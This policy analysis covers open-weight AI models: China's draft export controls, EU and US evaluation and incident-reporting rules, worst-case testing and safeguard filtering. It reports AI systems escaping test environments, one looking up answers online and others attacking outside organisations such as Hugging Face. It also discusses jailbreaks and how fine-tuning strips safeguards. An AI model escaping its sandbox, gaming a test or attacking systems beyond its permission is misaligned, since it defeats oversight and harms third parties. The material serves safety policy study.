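
On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of controlled technologies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the catalogue bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of a longer list. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI.

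Two entries in the draft concern cyberattacks. One would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and the other would restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. The ministry's spokesperson explained in CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry spokesperson answers reporters' questions* (2026) that non-state actors who obtained such technology could harm both China's security and everyone else's. Other entries protect Chinese secrets. Wallstreetcn's *Two ministries* (2026) mentions a ban on exporting models trained on what Chinese law calls core data, and on exporting powerful agents built mainly for defence, government and critical infrastructure.

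The draft would not restrict most of the AI trade. Foreigners could keep using controlled models through APIs, websites and apps. A developer would need a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad, but licences would be automatic for lower-risk arrangements, such as running the model in the developer's own overseas cloud. Open-source releases would also qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry describes as little more than filing a form. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would find it easier to obtain technology for joint projects. The controls would not apply to anything already public.

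That last exemption looks like the American one, but it covers only what is already public. A developer would need a licence to publish a restricted technology for the first time, even if the ministry granted it at once. The ministry could later refuse some releases without creating a new system.

Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they transfer or license listed technology abroad. They judge for themselves whether a model is covered. The form asks who will receive the model, although anyone can download an open release. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered within about a week. MiniMax's registration covers the open release and overseas licensing of some recent and forthcoming models, according to Cailian Press's *DeepSeek and MiniMax complete registration to take AI models overseas* (2026). Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear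 China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes an account linked to the state broadcaster as promising that companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual".

Analysts disagree about how much will change. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, sees the draft as a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open models. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), describes a system that prohibits the export of core large models and restricts the export of important ones. But Global Times, a state newspaper, describes the prohibited models as those trained on sensitive national data, which are probably not the ones companies want to publish.

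The events of the following weeks favour a modest reading. On 4 November, during the public consultation that closed on 15 November, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model to date.

The most important uncertainty is how the ministry will treat a general model that can write attack code. EconoTimes reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build attacks, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Mythos Preview. A developer could still publish a model like GLM-5.3 under an automatic licence if the ban on malicious-code technology covers only specialised tools, but if it covers any model with that skill, China has drafted one of the strictest limits on open weights in the world. The ministry has said that most entries have specific technical thresholds, so the answer may depend on a threshold that officials can tighten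 later without a new law.

### The American position

The United States has no licensing law for models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in Lawfare, treats the result as licensing in practice, because the government had also used export controls against Anthropic and asked OpenAI to limit a release. The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Outsiders cannot properly check this because, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in November.

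If the report is right, the American and Chinese systems cover opposite things. The United States examines closed models, which a developer can still correct or withdraw after release, and ignores open ones, which a developer can't. China lets foreigners use closed models freely through APIs but requires a registration or a licence when listed technology leaves the country. The American omission matters little today, because American open models trail Chinese ones by about three months, but it would make asking China to screen its open releases awkward for American officials.

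A law requiring American models to be screened before release would run into the First Amendment objection to prior restraints. A 1979 case shows how holdouts can strengthen that objection. A federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which is about as strong a reason for a prior restraint as a government can offer. Six months later a newspaper printed much the same information, and the government dropped its case. A judge asked to block an American model would want to know what the order would achieve if people could download a Chinese model with the same abilities.

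Requiring a licence before training might be easier to defend, because it would regulate how a company uses its chips and not what it publishes. The objection would probably return if the licence required the company to keep the weights private.

A safe harbour would avoid a ban. A developer that tested its model, waited before publishing and shared the results with the government would be protected from some lawsuits if a stranger later misused the model. A developer that skipped these steps could still publish, but without that protection. This rule is much less open to the free-speech objection because nobody needs permission to publish. It is also weaker, because courts may be reluctant to hold a publisher responsible for what a stranger did with a downloaded file, and developers that expect this would have little reason to seek the protection. The rule would also have almost no effect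 on a foreign company without American assets.

China's developers matter most to the spread of open models, and its government faces no equivalent legal obstacle, so it could stop them simply by telling them to. The government with the strictest limits on its power has weaker open models than China.

### Could both governments withhold the most dangerous models?

The two governments share some fears. Criminals with a capable open model could attack a hospital in either country. The Chinese draft lists non-state actors as a danger, and its additions in biology include a ban on exporting certain technologies for handling pathogens. The two governments have also agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions, and in September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports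 amid US rivalry* (2026).

An agreement to withhold a few models would be easier to check than a limit on training, because each country would only have to watch the internet for releases. If one broke the agreement, the other would know within hours, but could do nothing about the copies already made. Both countries could keep training such models for their own use, so neither would have to trust the other to stop.

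An agreement would mainly bind Chinese companies, because the strongest American models are already closed, and it would take away the releases that win China the most attention. Beijing may suspect that its real purpose is to protect the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic charge. It would probably want something in return, most obviously looser chip controls. Many in Washington would consider that too large a concession for restraint that Beijing could end at any time.

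It may also be impossible to withhold only the dangerous models. Finding flaws in programs takes many of the same skills as writing good ones, and Z.AI said that GLM-5.3's cyber abilities advanced faster than it expected late in training. If coding and cyber abilities improve together, a rule against publishing the models most useful to attackers would often stop companies from publishing their best coding models, which developers abroad most want. Biology might be a better place to start, since few customers choose a model for its knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and Huang's proposed list already includes it.

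The convergence is therefore real but narrow, and so far each country has acted on it alone. A cyberattack on China by someone using a Chinese model could quickly widen the convergence. The models used in such an attack would already be out of reach of any licence, so an agreement would apply only to later models.

Even a lasting agreement between the two governments would not cover other producers. Mistral publishes weights in France, and at least 21 of the government-backed projects in the index train models from scratch. These producers are weaker and would take longer to reach a withheld capability, but falling training costs would steadily help them catch up. The two governments would have to bring in the states with the strongest producers in time, starting with France, or treat the agreement as a delay and decide in advance how to use the extra time.

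## What can mandatory evaluation achieve once weights can be published?

An evaluation mandate makes developers test their models, so officials can learn what a model can do before deciding whether its developer may publish it. The results can keep a capability out of circulation only if someone with the power to refuse the release sees them before the weights are public. They are useful as a warning in far more cases, because anyone with enough chips can test a model after its weights are published.

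### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Testers start from a harm they want to prevent, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital, and work out which steps an attacker would find difficult. They cannot carry out the harm, so they choose safer tasks that need the same knowledge or skill. For biological weapons, many testers use WMDP-Bio, a public set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on virology and laboratory methods. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. The answers are harmless on their own, but a person who knows them is closer to being able to make a weapon. For cyberattacks, testers can run more realistic tests, as UK AISI and CAISI did when they set Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network days before its weights were due to be published.

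The testers then try to get the model's best performance by giving it tools, clear instructions and several attempts, as an attacker would. They compare its score with a reference, such as the scores of human experts, novices with a search engine, or models that are already public. Ideally the developer has decided beforehand which result will make it add safeguards or withhold the model.

A failed attempt is much weaker evidence of what a model can do than a successful one. If a model breaks into a network once, testers know it can. If it fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. Testers would need 100 straight failures to bring that upper limit down to 3%. Long attacks are expensive to test, so few testers run that many attempts, but a criminal with a downloaded model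 can keep trying.

Models can also distort a test. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from an isolated test environment and found the answers online. A score obtained that way does not measure the skill being tested, though the escape itself is worrying.

Even a well-run test goes out of date. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, says that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which can turn a chatbot into an agent that acts by itself. Programmers keep improving that software, so the same weights may be able to do more a year after release than when testers approved them. By then, the publisher of an open model can warn people about the danger but cannot recall the copies they have downloaded.

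### Why testers have to alter an open model

Customers of a closed model get it together with its developer's filters and monitoring, so testing the whole service gives a fair but imperfect idea of what most misusers could do with it. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But the developers can repair these faults.

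People who download a model can change it, so testing only the version the developer shipped can badly understate the danger. Tests by another nonprofit, SaferAI, show how much refusals can affect the results. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber test, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in cyberattacks or biology. When a model refuses, a low score is evidence about its safeguards. A regulator wants to know about those safeguards, among other things, if the model is closed, but users may remove an open model's safeguards within a week of its release. Testers therefore need a version that no longer refuses, and one they have trained to be as good as possible at the dangerous task, since a capable criminal group could do that too.

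OpenAI tested altered models in this way, which it called malicious fine-tuning, in 2025, before it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Its researchers trained one version to do as well as possible on tasks related to creating biological threats, and another to do the same in hacking contests. Both versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that it had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available, but OpenAI judged that it did not substantially advance the frontier, and published it.

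In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this approach sensible but object that OpenAI measured against a moving target, under its own framework and without outside oversight. OpenAI did ask outside experts to review the method, but none could have stopped the release. The moving target is the more serious problem, because if every developer may publish a model 5% more capable than the best open one, ten successive releases will raise the open frontier by 63% even though each developer passed its own test. The standard also depends on how careful other developers are. Within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

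Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since. OpenAI assumed in its tests that people would make them, so they are not evidence against its decision. But its conclusion is now out of date, because it compared gpt-oss with the models of mid-2025, and open models have since become far better at cyberattacks.

Worst-case testing is affordable for anyone who can train a large model. For a model with 100 billion active weights, extra training on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, which eight H100s at half speed could finish in under two days. Training the model by trial and error to complete long tasks would take more. People who know enough about pathogens or hacking to design the tasks and judge the results are scarcer than computing power. The work is also hazardous because it produces a more dangerous model than the original, which the testers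 have to guard or delete.

### Safeguards built into the weights

If developers could build safeguards that survived alteration, the worst-case version of a model would be less dangerous and a regulator could approve more releases. Most attempts have failed. Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, which tends to hide an ability without removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training could consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps, and often far fewer. One prominent method also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

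O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out of models from the start. They trained several small models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. Before training, a program checked every document against a list of terms that often appear in writing about biological threats. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed. In the strictest version, the researchers threw out the rest. In a milder version, for part of the data, a small AI classifier read the flagged documents and put back the ones it judged harmless. Checking the documents took less than 1% as much compute as the training.

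The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP-Bio. The filtered models did much worse on such questions, about as badly as models with the best older safeguards, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over ten times as much as models with the older safeguards could withstand.

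That is the best published result of its kind, but the resistance is modest compared with the computing power a serious attacker could use. By the European Commission's formula, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or seven hours on one H100 at half speed. The experiment cannot show what a month of training would do. An attacker would also have to find the right texts, which may be harder than getting the chips.

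The filtered models could also use dangerous information they had never learned if it was supplied in a prompt, for instance through a search tool. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, offered some protection against this. But none of the defences in the study held when the researchers combined several kinds of attack. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend filtering as one layer of defence among several. Filtering would be most effective against amateurs, who don't know what to look up.

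It is unclear whether filtering would work as well on a model the size of Kimi K3, which might infer some of the missing facts from the chemistry and biology that remain in its training data. Filtering may also work better for biology than for cyberattacks, because knowledge of a particular pathogen comes from a limited set of texts, while skill at attacking software overlaps with ordinary programming.

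Moonshot AI tried something similar for cyberattacks in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that the open release would not push the limits of what freely available models could do. Constantin reports the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
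| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still improved on its predecessor by almost 48 points, so Moonshot AI gave up only about a sixth of the possible gain. General training in coding seems to have supplied most of the rest. The removal also came late in training. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training after its main run, so it presumably kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about attacks during that run. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that such late changes are the easiest to reverse, but Moonshot AI's published figures compare only the two versions as trained, so they do not show how much of the missing skill a little extra training would restore.

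The table also shows that, by Moonshot AI's own count, DeepSeek's open model was already better at this test than the version Moonshot AI released. Withholding that extra capability therefore kept little from criminals, who could download DeepSeek's model. AISI also met no refusals in the tests that found the released model level with Claude Mythos 5. Moonshot AI deserves credit for accepting a worse score and publishing the comparison, which is more than most developers have done. Still, the episode suggests that removing attack material does not keep a strong coding model from being a capable attacker.

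### What EU law requires of open models

The EU AI Act is the most developed evaluation mandate in force. It requires every developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators and companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, usually because it crossed the compute threshold, its developer must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, and assess and mitigate the risks, according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

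The Act exempts open-source models from the documentation duty. To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Commission guidelines deny the exemption to models licensed only for non-commercial use, so many models that people call open source don't qualify. Even a fully open model loses the exemption if it poses systemic risk.

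| Kind of open-weight model | Technical documentation | Copyright policy and data summary | Notification, evaluation and mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free licence, no systemic risk | No | Yes | No |
| Restrictive licence, no systemic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systemic risk, any licence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Europe thus requires developers to test a dangerous model even if it is open. Whether a model falls in the last row depends mainly on the compute threshold, which has the same faults as any such threshold.

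A voluntary Code of Practice spells out what good testing means. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Other developers may show compliance in other ways. The Code calls for safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them, given how the developer plans to release the model. Özcan and colleagues explain that, for open models, the Code treats monitoring after release as difficult and emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. A strict reading of the Code calls for something close to OpenAI's worst-case tests. If no known safeguard can withstand tampering, that reading would also leave a developer no lawful way to publish a sufficiently dangerous model. The Commission has not yet had to say publicly whether it reads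 the Code this way.

Several of the duties fit open weights badly. Protecting a model from theft matters only until the developer publishes its weights. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission's first safety questions included security against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring of use after release. The publisher of an open model could fully answer only the question about evaluators.

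The Act assigns even less responsibility once someone modifies a model. Removing safeguards takes far too little compute to make anyone responsible as a developer, and a company that does cross the Act's compute limit is responsible only for its own changes. The original developer must consider foreseeable changes when it assesses risks, but it is not the developer of versions modified by others. So nobody has a duty under the Act to evaluate most altered copies. Anyone who uses one in an attack can still be prosecuted if the police identify them.

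### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any company with turnover below €500 million, so a young company could face a fine far above 3% of its sales.

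The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen would not tell Euractiv which companies had received safety questions. *When “Unreleased AI Models” Enter the Law's View* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that the recipients came from several regions and included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission has not published the full list.

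Since then, the Commission has put public pressure on American companies with closed models. In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the model repository Hugging Face, a spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December, there was no public sign that it had acted against an open-weight model from outside Europe, though Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for download for a month.

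That may change, since the powers are only four months old. The Commission also has few people to use them. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Earlier in the year, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results independently.

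Open weights make testing easier because the Commission can download a model and evaluate it itself. But it can't reliably tell from the file how much compute the developer used, which determines whether the strict duties apply.

Timing is the larger weakness. Huxiu points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. The Commission's guidelines are broader and apply the duties from the main training run onward if the developer intends to sell or publish the model in the EU. But the Act does not require the Commission's approval before release, so a developer may upload its weights on the first day of release.

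When a developer sells access in Europe first, the model is on the EU market before its weights are public, and the Commission can ask questions in the interval. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that interval was 12 days. A quick test is feasible, since UK AISI and CAISI produced preliminary results on Kimi K3 within a week of its launch. A quick legal order is less feasible, since nearly three months passed between the Commission's first requests and its November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

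### What a mandate could require before release

A mandate designed for open weights would differ from the European one in three ways. It would require developers to test altered versions of their models, up to a stated budget of compute and expert time, so that companies could not pass with minimal effort. It would require them to send the results to a regulator before publication. It would also set a minimum wait between the first sale of access and the release of the weights, long enough for government testers to repeat the most important tests. A 30-day wait would have kept Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights private for 18 more days, a minor burden for a company already selling the model.

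Lawmakers would still have to decide which test results justify refusing publication. They could set a fixed limit on how dangerous a model may be once altered. This limit would not rise with each release, but it would become pointless once a foreign developer published a model above it, because a refusal would then deprive local users and researchers of a model without keeping the capability from criminals. Lawmakers could instead compare each model with those already available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. No refusal would then be futile, but the limit would rise whenever a foreign developer released a more dangerous model. A sensible law might keep the fixed limit until a foreign open model had demonstrably passed it, then lift it for that capability alone. The regulator would need to test foreign models itself to know when that had happened.

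Withholding also harms defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, according to Hall, so it turned to a Chinese open model. A mandate that pushed every developer to remove cyber skills would leave security teams dependent on whatever special access closed developers chose to grant. Foerster told Hall that defence researchers can get such access from some companies, but academics who study attacks find it much harder. A regulator deciding whether to refuse publication should therefore count the defenders who would lose the model, probably a larger number for cyber skills than for knowledge of pathogens.

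Mandatory evaluation doesn't work on a developer the regulator can't reach, such as a company that sells nothing in Europe. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and no rule has prevented this since. The Next Web reported that Z.AI had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, although the company also helped Concordia AI write a framework recommending extra precautions for open models. A Chinese evaluation mandate could make those precautions compulsory, but only Beijing could impose one.

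### Testing after release

Published weights are easier for outsiders to examine than closed models. A government institute needs the developer's cooperation to measure what a closed model can do without its safeguards, as SaferAI found when Claude refused its tasks. It needs the weights, suitable chips and skilled staff to test an open model. AISI, CAISI, SaferAI, the security firm Irregular and Anthropic have tested Chinese open models, and none of them needed the developer's consent once the weights were published. A developer that publishes its weights therefore cannot keep the model's dangers secret for long by saying nothing about them.

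Evaluation results that arrive after a model's release cannot prevent it, but several groups can still use them. Software companies learn which kinds of flaw attackers will soon be able to find with little effort. Hosting companies learn which models to monitor more closely. Before making their next decision, officials in the developer's country learn which capabilities their last one allowed to be released.

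The earliest warning comes from tests of closed models. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as advance notice of when a capability will be available without a closed developer's protections. Governments therefore have reason to test closed models thoroughly even if they think those models are well protected. A developer's refusal to cooperate would leave everyone with less warning.

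Testers need to keep retesting open models because the original weights stay the same, but the software around them and the altered versions in circulation change. No law makes anyone responsible for this retesting. Once a newer model comes out, testers have less reason to retest the old one, even though criminals may still use it.

Publicity can also help attackers, because criminals can learn from a report which free models can break into weakly defended networks. Institutes limit this risk by publishing scores but withholding working attacks. For a popular model, the warning probably does more good than harm, because criminals can test the model themselves, while hospital managers are unlikely to.

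### Sharing results between governments

Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States founded a network of government AI safety institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China has its own AI safety body, which is not a member.

The network has mainly shared methods. In its joint exercises, several institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare the results to learn how much small differences in set-up change the scores. The first exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, which suits this work because every institute can run an identical copy. Members also work in pairs, as Britain and the United States did on Kimi K3.

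No treaty obliges national AI safety institutes to share their findings with each other. This matters little for open models, since any institute with the staff and the chips can repeat a test. It matters much more for closed models, because an institute usually gets early access under an agreement with the developer, which may restrict what it can pass on. A country without such an agreement may learn of a new capability only when the developer announces it. Several governments evidently consider the present arrangement too weak. Virkkunen called this autumn for closer cooperation among national safety organisations, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Finland and Norway, with 20 other countries and the EU's backing, have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. The Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI, although its own institute has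 continued to test foreign models.

A common method would be worth having even if the United States did not support a new body. If the members agreed on how to alter and test an open model, a developer could not dismiss a bad result as one government's bias, and a poorer country could rely on a richer one's findings. Findings about public models can also be useful outside the member countries. When British testers report that a Chinese model can attack company networks, officials in Beijing can read the report the same day, and only they could use it to hold back that developer's next set of weights.

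## Who can report incidents when nobody operates the model?

Incident reports record what has gone wrong in practice, which tests of a model's capabilities don't measure. Most AI reporting rules put the duty on the developer, because the developer of a closed model can look up what happened. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that when the model runs on a private machine. Victims can still report the harm, and governments can pass on the warning, but they often won't know which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all.

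### What reports are for

The most urgent use of a report is to warn others. If intruders break into a hospital's network through a flaw in its remote-access software, every other hospital that uses the software needs to know within hours. The warning must identify the flaw, but it is useful even if nobody knows which model found it.

Reports also help investigators find the cause of an incident, which requires knowing which model was involved and what instructions it received. If the model's weights are open, investigators who know the exact version can try to reproduce the behaviour on their own copy.

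Governments can use statistics from incident reports to set priorities, but the statistics will be misleading if some models are easier to identify than others. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with AI, half with closed models and half with open ones. If investigators can identify the model in 30 of the closed cases and only two of the open ones, closed models will account for 94% of the attacks with a known model.

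A prompt report can stop a government from mistaking a rival's accident for an attack. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, raised this danger in May 2026, according to the aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Such incidents have already happened. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken out of a training environment, and that Anthropic later found its own models had compromised three other organisations that month.

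Open weights add another way to misread an event, because the country a model comes from doesn't show who is running it. Even experts can misjudge who is behind a piece of software. In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), which used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had written it as an experiment.

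### One attack, three ways to run the model

Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI agent to break into a hospital in Belgium. The agent finds an unpatched flaw, steals a password, moves through the network and locks the patient records. An ambulance has to take a patient to a hospital farther away, and the patient dies. The hospital that was attacked sees the same thing whichever model the gang used, but the evidence available elsewhere depends on the model.

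In the first case the gang pays for a closed model. The agent program runs on the gang's computer, but it sends every result to the developer's servers and receives the next command from them. The developer's logs therefore hold the hospital's network addresses, the stolen password and the time of each step. Even if the developer doesn't notice the attack, investigators can later match the logs against the hospital's own records. In a similar case in September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and judged that the Chinese state backed the group. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified the victims it had identified.

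In the second case, the gang sends the same requests to an open-weight model on a commercial host. The host knows which model it ran and which customer paid, and it may have the full text of the exchange unless it has promised customers not to keep it. The developer sees none of this. If the gang rents bare chips instead, the host knows only that a customer used them for a few hours.

In the third case, the gang runs the model on its own machines. The hospital's investigators can recover the intruder's commands and any files left behind, but the conversation between the agent and the model stays on the gang's machines. Investigators could ask several open models to write similar attack code and compare the results. This would be weak evidence, because models that learned from the same sources may write similar code, and the gang may have altered its copy. The police would probably have to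 seize the machines to be sure which model the gang used.

Attackers sometimes make it easier to identify the model they used. In July 2025, Ukraine's national cyber-response team found malicious software that used a model to write commands as it ran. The software contained the name of the model, an open-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen, and the instructions sent to it through Hugging Face's hosting service. The team learned this by examining the software, without a report from Alibaba or Hugging Face.

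| | Who could see the model at work | Who must report under EU law | Evidence that names the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | The developer | The hospital; the developer, if it learns that its model was involved and the model poses systemic risk | Developer's logs |
| Open model on a commercial host | The host, if it keeps records | The hospital; the developer only if it somehow finds out, on the same condition | Host's logs and billing records; traces in the malicious software |
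| Open model on the gang's machines | Only the gang | The same as for a hosted model | Traces in the software, or seized machines |

The hospital appears in every row because NIS2, a separate EU cybersecurity law, covers it as a victim. A large hospital must send its national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. The final report must give the likely cause, but a hospital that knows only how the intruder got in can complete it without mentioning AI.

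### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so the Belgian attack would qualify.

The voluntary Code of Practice gives a developer two days to first report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. This works fairly well for a closed model, but the developer of a downloaded model may never learn of its model's involvement. In that case the period never starts, and the developer breaks no rule by not reporting.

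The Code partly allows for this. It suggests that developers look for incidents in police reports, the news, research papers and social media, and make it easy for users and other companies to report problems. These methods could alert an open-weight developer to an attack, but only after somebody else had identified the model. In the Belgian example, investigators would have to tell the developer which model was used, although that is the one fact they needed from the developer.

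California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
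- a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk

The first means little once the weights are public, and usually only the developer could notice the last. For the second, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. One death in Belgium would not meet that threshold, so California's law would probably not require a report in any of the three cases.

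The law also requires the office to accept reports from the public. A hospital in Fresno could therefore report an attack that used an open model, though SB 53 would not require it to. From 2027 the office must publish yearly anonymised summaries of the reports it receives, and these will probably overstate the share of incidents caused by closed models.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. Its definitions largely follow California's, so it has the same gap, and its shorter deadline does not help when a developer never learns of the incident.

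The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting format for AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 items, seven of them mandatory, include what happened, who was harmed, how severely, and which AI system was involved. The format creates no duty to report, but it gives governments a way to compare the reports they collect. It also assumes less about the reporter than the EU and American laws do, so a hospital, a journalist or a police force could fill it in. Without logs, though, they would have to leave out most of the details about the model.

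None of these rules clearly requires a host to report a customer's crime. The AI Act makes the model's developer responsible for reporting. NIS2 covers large cloud companies, but only for incidents that affect their own services, which an attack launched by a paying customer may not disrupt. Requiring hosts to report would close much of the gap in the second case, since they are the only lawful businesses that can observe the model in use.

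### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, but achieved little. The United States sent technical experts, while China, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Later that year the two presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The governments then held no official talks on AI risk for more than two years.

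President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington had issued no parallel statement.

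Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the purpose of the talks was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That made open-weight models a main concern, since criminals can download them. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised against using the talks to press China to restrict its open models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. They suggested that experts from both countries work on making open models more secure and regularly exchange testing methods without bargaining over them.

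Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. The first session took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, which also dealt with tariffs, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in New York, Bessent proposed to He Lifeng, China's vice premier, that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Holding the talks under the trade mechanism gave them senior negotiators and a regular schedule, but also made them harder to separate from chip controls, which Xi Jinping wanted loosened.

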